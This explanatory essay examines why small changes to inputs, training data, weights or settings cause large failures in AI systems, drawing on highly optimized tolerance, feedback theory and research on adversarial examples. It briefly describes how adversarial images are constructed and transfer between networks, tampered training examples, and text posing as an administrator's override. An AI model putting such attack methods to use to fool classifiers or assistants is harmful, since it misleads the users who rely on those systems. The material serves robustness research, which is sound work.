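# Small perturbations that cause large failures in AI systems

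## Small perturbations and where they enter an AI system

A perturbation is a change to an AI system's input, training data, internal numbers or settings, and it is small if people would expect it not to matter. Most small perturbations have no effect that anyone notices, but some cause large failures, and researchers disagree about why.

On April 16, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new instruction for its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. A broader evaluation then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the harm to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes.

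### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix a bug. The reply depends on the programmer's message and on a long chain of work by other people, most of it done months earlier.

The assistant's core is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by some factor, adds up the results and passes a number on. Those factors are the network's weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them or more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm sets the weights during training by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves.

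A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Longer or rarer words may split into several tokens, according to Dartmouth's *AI Tokens General Guide*. The network turns the tokens it receives into lists of numbers, then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. A reply of a few hundred words takes hundreds of rounds, and because every round works from the tokens already picked, one odd choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

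Developers produce the weights in several stages. They collect and clean a huge body of text, then train the network on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, for example, or writes better code. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* points out that many developers start at the fine-tuning stage, with a model somebody else trained, and so inherit any unexpected behavior it has.

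A model is one part of an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The system's developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message that cover which tools to use, what tone to take and how long to make the answers. The developer also sets defaults, such as how long the model reasons before it replies.

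The model then has to be run for users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this serving stage for its Claude models. The company runs them on three kinds of chip and splits each model across tens of chips or more. Software directs each request to a server. After the network produces its probabilities, the software discards the least likely tokens and draws one of the rest at random. It typically keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. The programmer sees output only after these steps.

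A small change can enter this chain at four places.

1. The input. Typos, a reordered list of options, an irrelevant sentence, a sticker on a road sign. Whoever can put text or images in front of the system can make such a change, and for an assistant that reads web pages and files that includes a great many strangers.
2. The training data. A few odd or tampered examples, in the original training or in fine-tuning, leave their trace in the weights. Every later user gets the altered model, though the effect may stay hidden until some particular input brings it out.
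3. The weights and the arithmetic. A memory fault can alter one stored number among billions, or a defective chip can get a sum wrong. Even healthy chips round.
4. The settings. A line in the system prompt, a default, a rule about which server handles which request. One edit can reach all users on the same day.

Rounding errors occur because computers keep a fixed number of digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of a machine that keeps three digits, so 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Rounding makes the order of addition matter. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same question can therefore produce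 slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is, even when the hardware is working correctly.

The boundary between input and settings is somewhat arbitrary. The network receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. The system prompt counts as a setting because a developer changes it, and each change applies to every user.

### Sensitivity, and what "small" means

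The natural way to compare these cases is a ratio:

sensitivity = size of the change in output ÷ size of the change in input

A system with a ratio below 1 damps a disturbance, and one with a ratio above 1 amplifies it. The same ratio can be measured between two layers of a model. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a question and a reworded version of it and measure how far apart the network's internal numbers for the two are at one layer. They measure again some layers later and divide the later distance by the earlier one. They note that the result describes one pair of inputs and guarantees nothing about any other pair. A harmless rewording can also have a ratio above 1.

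One reason is that the ratio leaves out direction. The internal state of a language model is a list of thousands of numbers, and a difference of a given size may point toward a wrong answer or toward something that has no bearing on the answer. Hu and colleagues split the later difference into a part that runs along the earlier one and a part at right angles to it. If q stands for the proportional growth along the old direction and ρ for the relative length of the sideways part, then

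ratio² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

Reversing the sideways part changes neither q nor ρ, so the ratio stays the same, but the effect on the answer may switch from helpful to harmful.

Small perturbations can also cause large failures because a model's answer changes abruptly when a different option takes the top score. Suppose a model scores the right option at 5.1 and its closest rival at 5.0. A shift of 0.2 in the rival's favor flips the answer, but the same shift would not change it if the right option led by 3. Explaining such a failure therefore requires knowing how large the lead was before the perturbation, which an accuracy score does not show.

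The size of a change to an input is harder to measure than the size of the resulting change in output, because there is no neutral measure of it. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left alters most of its pixel values, though a viewer would hardly notice. For text, Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, measures a change as 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. By that formula, cutting the word "not" from "Do not delete the backup files" is a change of only about 7%, but it reverses the instruction, so a model should act differently afterwards. For conflicting instructions, Golsefid uses a separate five-step scale of severity, from a mild suggestion to text that poses as an administrator's override.

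One can measure a perturbation to training data by counting the examples it affects, but a hundred examples are 10% of a fine-tuning set of a thousand and a negligible fraction of a dataset of billions. Counting changed lines of configuration is even less informative, because a single line can change the number format of the entire network.

The remaining option is to rely on human judgment, which researchers have tried to define in more than one way. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models handle altered prompts, counts a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes changes that a person cannot detect, changes that a person can see but that leave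 the content intact, and inputs that merely look unsuspicious. In its example of the second kind, a pirate crops the video of a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter, and viewers can see the cropping but do not mind.

A claim that "a tiny change broke the model" can thus be true by one measure and false by another. Human judgment is the vaguest of these measures, but it matters most in practice because people do not test for changes they believe are irrelevant.

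### Searching for harm, or stumbling on it

A worst-case perturbation is a small change found by deliberately searching for the one that does the most harm. The best-known result of such a search is the adversarial example, an altered input that a model gets wrong although a person sees little or no difference. An ordinary perturbation arises by accident or in normal use, as when a customer misspells a word or an engineer updates a library. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) treat prompts with the same meaning but different wording as a problem in its own right, with no attacker involved.

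A linear classifier shows how much more damage a targeted change can do than random noise of the same size. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above or below a threshold. Someone who knows the weights can change every value slightly in the direction that pushes the total the wrong way, so the effects add up. Random noise pushes the total up through some values and down through others, so most of its effect cancels. For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that random noise must be larger than a targeted change by a factor of √d to do the same damage, where d is the number of input values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. Large neural networks are not linear, so this figure does not apply to them directly, but the reasoning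 explains why a system can pass any number of random tests and still fail on a very small targeted change. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) makes the same point about random testing.

Performance, accordingly, has an average and a worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give the definitions. If f is the classifier, x an image and y its correct label, the two are:

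average case: the expected value of P(f(c(x)) = y), over alterations c such as fog, blur or noise, weighted by how often each occurs

worst case: the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y), over all added changes δ smaller than some budget b

They also define consistency as the probability that a slightly altered image gets the same label as the original, whether or not that label is correct, so a classifier that labels every image "toucan" would have a perfect score.

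Robustness means keeping a stated behavior under a stated set of perturbations, and a system can be robust to one set and fragile to another. Whether worst-case or average performance matters more depends on who uses the system. A bank's fraud filter faces people who search for its weak points, so its worst case matters more, while a dictation program is better judged by its average performance across accents and background noise. This distinction is less clear at large scale. At a billion requests a day, a failure that affects one request in a million happens a thousand times daily, so ordinary use starts to expose rare failures as a deliberate search would.

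Failures in a machine-learning system can be hard to notice. MLSysBook's textbook chapter *Robust AI* starts by contrasting conventional software, which tends to fail with a crash or an error message, with machine-learning systems, which often keep running but produce worse output. Users' reports of this decline are hard to tell apart from ordinary complaints. Anthropic had this problem with its serving faults in 2025, when its evaluations failed to capture what users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Such failures are also hard to count because a slightly worse answer, unlike a crash, usually leaves no record.

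### Three views, five questions

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argue that optimizing a system, whether an organism or a machine, to withstand common disturbances also makes it fragile, so that it fails badly under rare or new ones. If this is true of AI, engineers can move or guard a network's weak points but cannot remove them all.

The computer scientist Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that models respond to real patterns that people cannot see, such as faint regularities in an image that help predict its label. On their account, an adversarial example alters these patterns, and the change is small only by human standards.

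The working assumption of people who repair AI systems is that most of these failures are ordinary engineering faults. These people include engineers at Anthropic and Thinking Machines, who traced odd behavior to particular pieces of code. If they are right, someone can usually find the cause, fix it and add a test, and the failure reveals little about optimization or perception.

All three could be true of different failures. The dispute is over which covers most cases, and the answer depends on five questions.

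1. Are stronger models less sensitive to irrelevant changes in their input? If the sensitivity comes from immature engineering, it should fall as models improve. If it is the price of optimization, it should turn up somewhere else.
2. Does damage to a few weights or calculations stay contained? A robust-yet-fragile network should withstand nearly all such damage and collapse under a little of it in the wrong place. Patterns hidden in the data have little bearing here.
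3. Does a quirk in the training data stay contained? There is less reason to expect so if models pick up regularities that a person reading the data would miss, because then ordinary inspection would miss them too.
4. Are brains less fragile than neural networks? Carlson and Doyle's argument covers organisms, so a brain without comparable weak points would count against it.
5. How often do small causes produce large failures without an attacker? If nearly every known case took a deliberate search, the problem belongs mostly to security. If normal use throws them up regularly, better defenses against attackers will leave much of it untouched.

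## The view that fragility is the price of optimization

A power grid can lose a line or a generator without a blackout, and then fail across a whole region after a fault that looked no worse. A cell withstands heat, starvation and injury, yet one altered gene may kill it. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle trace both the toughness and the collapse to the way limited protection is allocated. An engineer, or natural selection, gets the best average result by using it against common disturbances, which leaves little for rare ones and nothing for unforeseen ones. They named this mechanism highly optimized tolerance, and the systems it produces are usually described as "robust yet fragile".

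On this view, a design's weak points come from the same process as its good performance. In *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson and Doyle (2002) call a system's intricate structure and its robust-yet-fragile behavior "inevitably intertwined".

### A forest with firebreaks

Their first model is a square grid in which each cell holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on one cell. If the cell is empty, nothing burns, but if it holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through neighboring cells. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over all the places the spark might land. A high yield requires dense planting, which also lets fire spread.

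Random planting handles this conflict badly. Below a critical density, about 59% on a large grid, the trees form small separate clusters and a spark burns almost nothing. Above it, one cluster stretches across the whole grid, and the yield falls toward zero as the planting gets denser. A designer can plant well above the critical density by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle used a 32-by-32 grid on which most sparks fell near one corner. Their program planted trees one at a time, each in the cell that gave the highest expected yield, and the yield rose above 0.9. The finished forest had many small plots near the corner where most sparks fell and large stands far from it.

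This forest is fragile in two ways. One stray tree in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next plot, and if sparks start to fall in new places, they land on the large stands. Carlson and Doyle calculated that if sparks fall evenly on a forest designed for a bell-shaped distribution of them, the probability of a fire grows in proportion to its size. A random forest has neither weakness, because moving a few trees or changing where the sparks fall doesn't affect its fire statistics, but it produces far less timber. Carlson and Doyle stress that the grid is not a realistic model of any specific system.

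Optimization can produce fragile systems without a designer. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, started with 1,000 random grids, let them reproduce with an occasional mutation of one cell, and removed those with the lowest yields. Half the grids, the "hares", were scored on only the latest spark, and the other half, the "tortoises", on an average over all possible sparks. Both kinds evolved firebreaks, but the hares lost theirs in the corner where sparks were rare. They grew denser there and crowded out the tortoises for long periods, until a spark hit that corner and killed nearly all the hares. The program always kept the best 50 of each kind, so the hares recovered and the cycle began again. Mutation and selection worked the same way for both kinds, but scoring on only the latest spark made the evolved grids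 more fragile.

### The resource model

The trade-off does not depend on the geography of a forest. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, recast it as a problem of dividing a budget. Disturbances come in several kinds. Kind i has probability pᵢ, receives a share rᵢ of a fixed protective resource, and causes a loss lᵢ that shrinks as the share grows. In the simplest case the designer chooses the shares so as to

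minimize the sum of pᵢ · lᵢ, where lᵢ = −log rᵢ and the rᵢ sum to 1

With natural logarithms, a kind of disturbance that gets the entire resource causes no loss, and each halving of its share adds 0.69. At the best division, moving a sliver of resource from one kind to another must bring no gain. An extra sliver for kind i lowers the expected loss at the rate pᵢ/rᵢ, so this ratio has to be the same for every kind. Since the probabilities and the shares both sum to 1, the ratio is 1, and

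rᵢ = pᵢ

Each kind of disturbance gets protection in proportion to how often it occurs. The mathematics is the same as in Claude Shannon's theory of data compression, where frequent symbols get short codes and rare ones get long codes.

Suppose there are three kinds of disturbance, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The tuned design gives each kind a share equal to its probability, and a more cautious design gives each a third.

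| Disturbance | Expected odds | Tuned share | Loss in tuned design | Loss with equal shares | Changed odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| Occasional | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

Under the expected odds, the tuned design loses 0.36 on average and the cautious one loses 1.10. If the odds change to 0.61, 0.09 and 0.30, the tuned design loses 1.66, while the cautious design, with its equal shares, still loses 1.10. The tuned design had the same weak spot under the old odds, but it added little to the average loss.

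However, the odds must shift a lot before the ranking reverses. If probability moves from the common kind to the rare one, equal shares become the better choice only when the rare kind reaches about 17%, so a design tuned to slightly wrong odds still does better than equal shares.

How unevenly the best design distributes protection depends on how fast extra protection reduces the loss. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, use a loss proportional to (r⁻ᵈ − 1)/d, where d is the number of dimensions in which damage spreads. As d approaches 0, this becomes −log r. For a given d, the best share is proportional to p raised to the power 1/(1 + d). For a flat forest, with d = 2, the three shares in the example are 59%, 28% and 13%, so the rare kind gets thirteen times as much protection as before. Anyone applying the theory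 to a neural network would need to know what corresponds to d there.

### Feedback and the Bode integral

A second argument comes from control engineering. Feedback means using a system's output to correct its input, as a thermostat does. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, begins with the telephone amplifiers of the 1920s, whose vacuum tubes drifted so much that somebody had to adjust them every hour. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, sent part of the output back to oppose the input. If the tubes amplify a signal A times and a fraction β of the output returns, the overall gain is

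A / (1 + Aβ)

which is close to 1/β when Aβ is large. With A = 100,000 and β = 0.1 the gain is 9.999, and if the tubes lose half their strength it is 9.998. The gain now depends on the two resistors that set β. In Khammash's example, a 1% error in either resistor shifts the output by about 0.9%. This was an excellent bargain, because precise resistors are much easier to make than precise tubes.

Disturbances that vary over time obey a stricter rule. Let |S(ω)| be the factor by which feedback scales a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. Below 1 the feedback damps it, and above 1 the feedback amplifies it. The Bode sensitivity integral, in the general form that Khammash gives, is

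∫ log|S(ω)| · f(ω) dω = constant

where neither the weighting f nor the constant depends on how strong the feedback is. Damped frequencies contribute negative logarithms. If an engineer strengthens the feedback to make them more negative, other frequencies have to contribute more on the positive side.

Khammash's biological example is a tissue that renews itself. When a stem cell divides, each daughter either remains a stem cell or matures into a working cell that no longer divides. Feedback lowers the chance that a daughter remains a stem cell as the number of working cells rises. When injury or disease makes the death rate of working cells rise and fall slowly, their number barely changes, and stronger feedback steadies it further. At intermediate speeds, their number varies more than it would without feedback, and stronger feedback makes this worse. The correction takes time to work through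 the stem cells, so at some speeds it arrives after the disturbance has reversed. Khammash also reports a yeast experiment in which salt-like stress that rose and fell at one particular frequency severely slowed growth, although the cells' stress response copes with a steady rise.

Removing feedback would not make a system safer. In Lander, Gokoffski and colleagues' *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* (2009), a model of tissue growth with the feedback removed produces 74% more mature cells when one probability of self-renewal rises by 5%, from 0.45 to 0.4725.

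The constant in the integral depends on the layout. If daughter cells have a third option, such as becoming another cell type or going dormant, the same strength of feedback damps disturbances much better and the amplified peak shrinks. Khammash compares this with the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Several teams failed to find a control system that met the robustness requirements, which might have been easy to meet with a more conventional airframe.

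Some feedback circuits do not have a related trade-off. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation*, modeled five simple gene circuits and tried to reduce their sensitivity to two biochemical parameters at a time. In two circuits, reducing one sensitivity increased another, while in the other three both could be reduced together. These results concern steady protein levels and do not affect the Bode integral, but they count against any general rule that making a system more robust to one thing makes it less robust to another. Circuits without the trade-off are not necessarily robust, since one of the three, in which a gene activates itself, always amplified changes in feedback strength.

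### Useful machinery and its diseases

Sickle-cell disease is the standard example of a tiny genetic change with large effects. A single A becomes a T in the gene for one of hemoglobin's protein chains, so the chain contains the amino acid valine instead of glutamic acid. Valine repels water and leaves a sticky patch on the molecule. When the hemoglobin releases its oxygen, the molecules join into long, stiff fibers that bend the red blood cell into a sickle shape. These cells block small vessels and break apart early.

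Highly optimized tolerance may explain why this change does so much harm when most do little. Hemoglobin makes up about a third of a red cell's weight, which lets the cell carry oxygen very well but also puts every sticky molecule close to others. But people with one altered copy of the gene are mostly healthy and have some protection against severe malaria, so natural selection has kept the mutation common where malaria is common.

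Cancer also depends on machinery the body needs. Cells must divide to heal wounds and replace worn tissue, and mutations that disable the controls on division let them form tumors. Type 2 diabetes may be a similar case. During hunger or infection, it helps if muscle and fat respond less to insulin, because more sugar then stays in the blood for the brain and immune system. With plentiful food and little exercise, this weak response can last for years, until the pancreas can no longer make enough insulin to overcome it. Evolution may have favored the response for hard times, but the evidence for this hypothesis is much weaker than the evidence on how insulin works.

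Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, generalize from such cases. They argue that most of the complexity in an advanced machine or an organism lies in its control systems, which are also the main source of extreme fragility when they fail or an outsider takes them over. Their engineering example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight after the same software fault crashed the backup flight computer and, moments later, the main one. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no use in that phase of the flight. Extra protective parts can still be worth having. According to *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and complexity in biology, selection can favor a new part as long as the conditions it protects against are more frequent and more damaging than those it makes dangerous.

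Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, tried to test the theory on the cell cycle, the sequence of steps by which a cell grows and divides. They reasoned that if the theory holds, the steps to which the cycle is most sensitive should often be the ones that go wrong in cancer and that drugs can usefully attack. They took three published mathematical models of the cycle, varied the parameters at random, typically 500 times, and measured how strongly each step affected the behavior of the whole. In a model of the checkpoint that stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing, 13 of 40 steps accounted for 95% of the sensitivity. Reaching 95% took 29 of 44 steps in a model of an earlier checkpoint, before the cell copies its DNA, and 57 of 74 in a model of the whole cycle. Nayak and colleagues then compared the sensitive steps with published research and drug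 trials, and reported a strong correlation between fragility and how well a treatment worked.

This supports the theory less than it seems to. A system that is robust almost everywhere and fragile in a few places should have most of its sensitivity in a few steps, and only the first model comes close to that. In the other two models, about two thirds or more of the steps mattered. The match with cancer drugs is also hard to interpret, because biologists build both their models and drugs around the proteins they already consider central.

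### Objections and replies

Most mutations do little, even though organisms are supposed to be finely tuned. This fits the theory, which predicts fragility in only a few places, and Zhou, Carlson and Doyle cite the harmless mutations as evidence for it. They point out that a few hundred genes are enough for life in an ideal laboratory environment, while free-living bacteria often have thousands, most of which a laboratory strain can lose without dying. They argue that the extra genes mainly control the cell's responses to changes in its surroundings, so losing them has a visible effect only when the surroundings change.

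If so, organisms that can live in more environments should also be better at surviving genetic damage. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* tests this on metabolic models of 489 strains of bacteria and fungi and finds no correlation between a network's robustness and the variety of environments that support growth. This weakens the reply but does not refute it, because the genes that Zhou, Carlson and Doyle refer to are mostly regulatory, and the metabolic models do not include regulation.

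A second dispute concerns power laws, in which large events are rarer than small ones but much more common than under a bell curve. All versions of the resource model except the logarithmic one produce power laws in the size of losses, and Carlson and Doyle first presented their theory partly to explain such laws. Self-organized criticality explains them without any design. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) describes its version of the forest, in which a tree sprouts in every empty cell with the same fixed probability. Such systems drift by themselves to a critical state in which events of all sizes occur.

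Carlson and Doyle answer that power laws are the least important feature of their theory. The optimized forest is denser than the critical one, has smaller fires on average and consists of orderly plots. A small random rearrangement can ruin it but hardly affects the critical forest. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle add that grids which start at the critical point evolve away from it. These are good replies, but they no longer rely on power laws as evidence for the theory. The review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* treats highly optimized tolerance as one of several mechanisms that generate power laws. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to postulate three other power laws to obtain theirs. A record of AI failures that followed a power law would therefore not favor this theory over its rivals.

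Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, accept the model but question what it implies. A forester who maximizes the average yield accepts an occasional enormous fire. Newman and colleagues made the forester averse to large losses and recalculated the best layout. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with strong risk aversion, and fires that destroy everything no longer occurred. They conjecture that such a forest would also suffer less from gaps in its firebreaks or from sparks in new places, because its largest plots are smaller.

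The three-way example behaves similarly. If the designer divides a tenth of the resource equally and tunes the rest, the loss under the expected odds rises only from 0.36 to 0.38, but after the odds change it is 1.25 instead of 1.66. Severe fragility then seems to come from optimizing an average with nothing held back, and accepting a slightly higher expected loss removes much of it. Carlson and Doyle themselves mention that engineers commonly settle for less than the peak yield. Newman and colleagues warn that the increase in expected loss could be larger in other models.

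The most damaging complaint is that the theory explains failures more easily than it predicts them. After any collapse, somebody can say that the system was not built for that particular disturbance. Carlson and Doyle concede that it is hard to know in advance which details of such a system matter. Their own example, forest fires, shows the problem. Newman and colleagues calculated that the number of fires above a given size should fall off with an exponent of 3/2, but for real fires the figure is about 1/2. Manning and colleagues get 1/2 from a version in which firebreaks are scarce, and show that the two versions describe different regimes. The theory is therefore compatible with either number until somebody determines which regime a forest is in.

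A partial remedy is to state the behavior and the disturbances in advance, as Alderson and Doyle's definition of robustness requires. Someone who also states what a system was optimized for can predict, at the risk of being wrong, that small changes will do the most harm where the original disturbances were rarest and in the parts that keep damage from spreading.

### Frank's argument that protection lets components decay

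In *Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank draws a related conclusion from how bodies evolve defenses against cancer. When a body that already has several defenses gains another, it is safer at first. But a failure in one of the older defenses now matters less, so natural selection removes fewer of the mutations that weaken it. Over many generations the older defenses decay, and the body comes to depend on the new one. Losing the new defense would then leave the body more vulnerable to cancer than it was before that defense evolved.

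Computer storage went through the same process within a few decades. Disk drives used to be expensive, partly because a failure could destroy the only copy of the data. Engineers then spread data over arrays of disks, with enough duplication to rebuild a failed disk's contents. Since a single failure no longer did much harm, they could use cheaper disks that fail more often.

Frank thinks the logic is so simple that it must be true, and doubts only how much of biology it explains. He says compelling biological examples are hard to find because one would have to trace both the origin of a protection and the later decline of the parts beneath it. He calls the disk arrays the best case he could find. Carlson and Doyle expect weakness where disturbances are rare, whereas Frank expects it behind any protection that works well, including protection against common disturbances.

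Frank draws only a limited comparison with AI. Each new layer of protection makes an organism's control network deeper and more densely connected, and artificial networks with these properties learn remarkably well. He suggests that life may owe part of its evolutionary success to the same kind of wiring, but he does not claim that the parts of a neural network decay. The nearest parallel to that decay in AI may be in the engineering work around the model. When a model recovers from most isolated mistakes, as Anthropic's did during its serving faults in 2025, engineers have less reason to find and repair a faulty component.

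### What must hold for a trained model

Carlson and Doyle's theory requires a process that optimizes an average, and training a language model fits this almost exactly. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log r, where r is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so this is the resource model's formula. Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text, is the exponential of this average. In the example, changing the odds raises the tuned design's perplexity from 1.4 to 5.3, while the perplexity with equal shares stays at 3.

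It is less clear whether different situations compete for a scarce resource. A model computes new probabilities for every context, so common kinds of text do not take probability away from rare ones. They may compete for weights or for influence during training, but large networks seem to have more weights than they need. Frank notes that these networks typically have enough parameters to overfit their training data, yet they still do well on new data, for reasons that remain a puzzle.

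The resource model also assumes that protecting against one kind of disturbance affects protection against others only by drawing on a shared budget. But learning often carries over between tasks. If practice on misspelled English also makes a model better at misspelled French, protecting against the common case partly protects against the rare one, and the trade-off weakens or disappears. No single designer optimizes the whole product, either. One company may train the model while another writes the system prompt. This is closer to the setup in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, in which many self-interested players decide independently.

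The view also depends on conditions in use differing from those in training, since a tuned design remains the best one while the probabilities it was tuned for hold. Conditions probably do differ for any widely used model, but the size of the difference varies, and in the example a moderate shift did little harm.

The Bode integral applies only to feedback that runs over time, and a network that labels a single image has no such feedback. An assistant that checks and corrects its own work does have a feedback loop, but the standard form of the integral covers only linear systems, and language models are nonlinear.

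The biggest gap between the theory and adversarial examples is that the theory is about rare disturbances, while adversarial examples involve small ones. In the forest model, every spark is the same size, and the theory explains why some places are undefended. The theory covers adversarial examples only if a slightly altered photograph counts as a rare event, on the grounds that natural images hardly ever vary in that direction and so training never penalized the model for reacting to it. That is plausible, but some of the sensitivity has a simpler source. A linear classifier is far more vulnerable to targeted changes than to random noise whatever its weights are, even if they were picked at random. A fair test of the theory would therefore compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same design, or with itself earlier in training, and measure whether the fragility grew as the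 network improved.

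## The view that models respond to real patterns people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues look for a model's weak points in the evidence it uses all the time, rather than in conditions it rarely met, as Carlson and Doyle do. This evidence includes faint patterns of texture and color that people don't notice. Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, however it arrives at them, so it comes to depend on any pattern that reliably occurs with one kind of object.

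### The discovery and the linear explanation

The puzzle dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a wrong label of their choosing. They found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they tried. On handwritten digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet about half still got the right label.

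The altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to create them. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20% error rate in a network with layers of 100, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors. Many altered images also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so a quirk of one training run would not explain the errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks fail for the same reason as linear classifiers: many tiny changes add up. With n input values, weights of average size m and a change of ε per value, a targeted change shifts a linear classifier's score by

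ε · m · n

If a color image has 150,528 values and the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, can shift the score by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size typically shift it by about 0.015. Many classifiers treat the score as the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 5.9 multiplies the odds of a label by more than 300, while the random shift changes them by about 1.5%.

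This arithmetic depends on weights staying the same size as images grow. If an image had ten times as many values and the weights were a tenth as large, the coordinated shift would still be 5.9.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. When they calculated small changes to images of digits as if a deep network were linear, the network mislabeled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on such images cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.

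Later measurements count against the linear assumption. Many networks are linear only within patches of the input space, and their slope changes at the boundaries between patches. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tracked networks' outputs along straight lines through the space of images. An image and its adversarial version lay in different patches, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction.

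Untrained linear classifiers are also vulnerable to small perturbations. *Feature Averaging* (2024) cites a series of theoretical studies showing that deep networks with random weights have many adversarial examples too. Neither optimization nor hidden patterns can explain this part of the fragility, because these models have not been trained.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

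Ilyas and colleagues call any number computed from an image a feature, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They label two classes y = +1 and y = −1, rescale each feature f to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and define

usefulness: the average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness: the average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ), over all allowed changes δ

A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive and its robust usefulness is negative.

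Suppose cats and dogs differ in two measurements, faint texture and ear shape. For texture, cats average +0.1 and dogs −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For ear shape, cats average +1 and dogs −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture separates the animals perfectly, while ear shape identifies the right animal 84% of the time. If someone then shifts each measurement by up to 0.2, the usefulness of texture falls from 0.995 to −0.995, so it indicates the wrong animal every time, while that of ear shape falls only from 0.71 to 0.57. Training for accuracy favors texture, but a person who can't see such small differences has to rely on ear shape.

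The main experiment tested whether real photographs contain features of this kind.

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on correctly labeled photographs.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
3. They altered the photograph very slightly, so that the network gave it the target label.
4. They stored the altered photograph under that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabeled.
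5. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful. Its accuracy on the ordinary photographs was as follows.

| Training collection | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
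| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs in a few broad classes.

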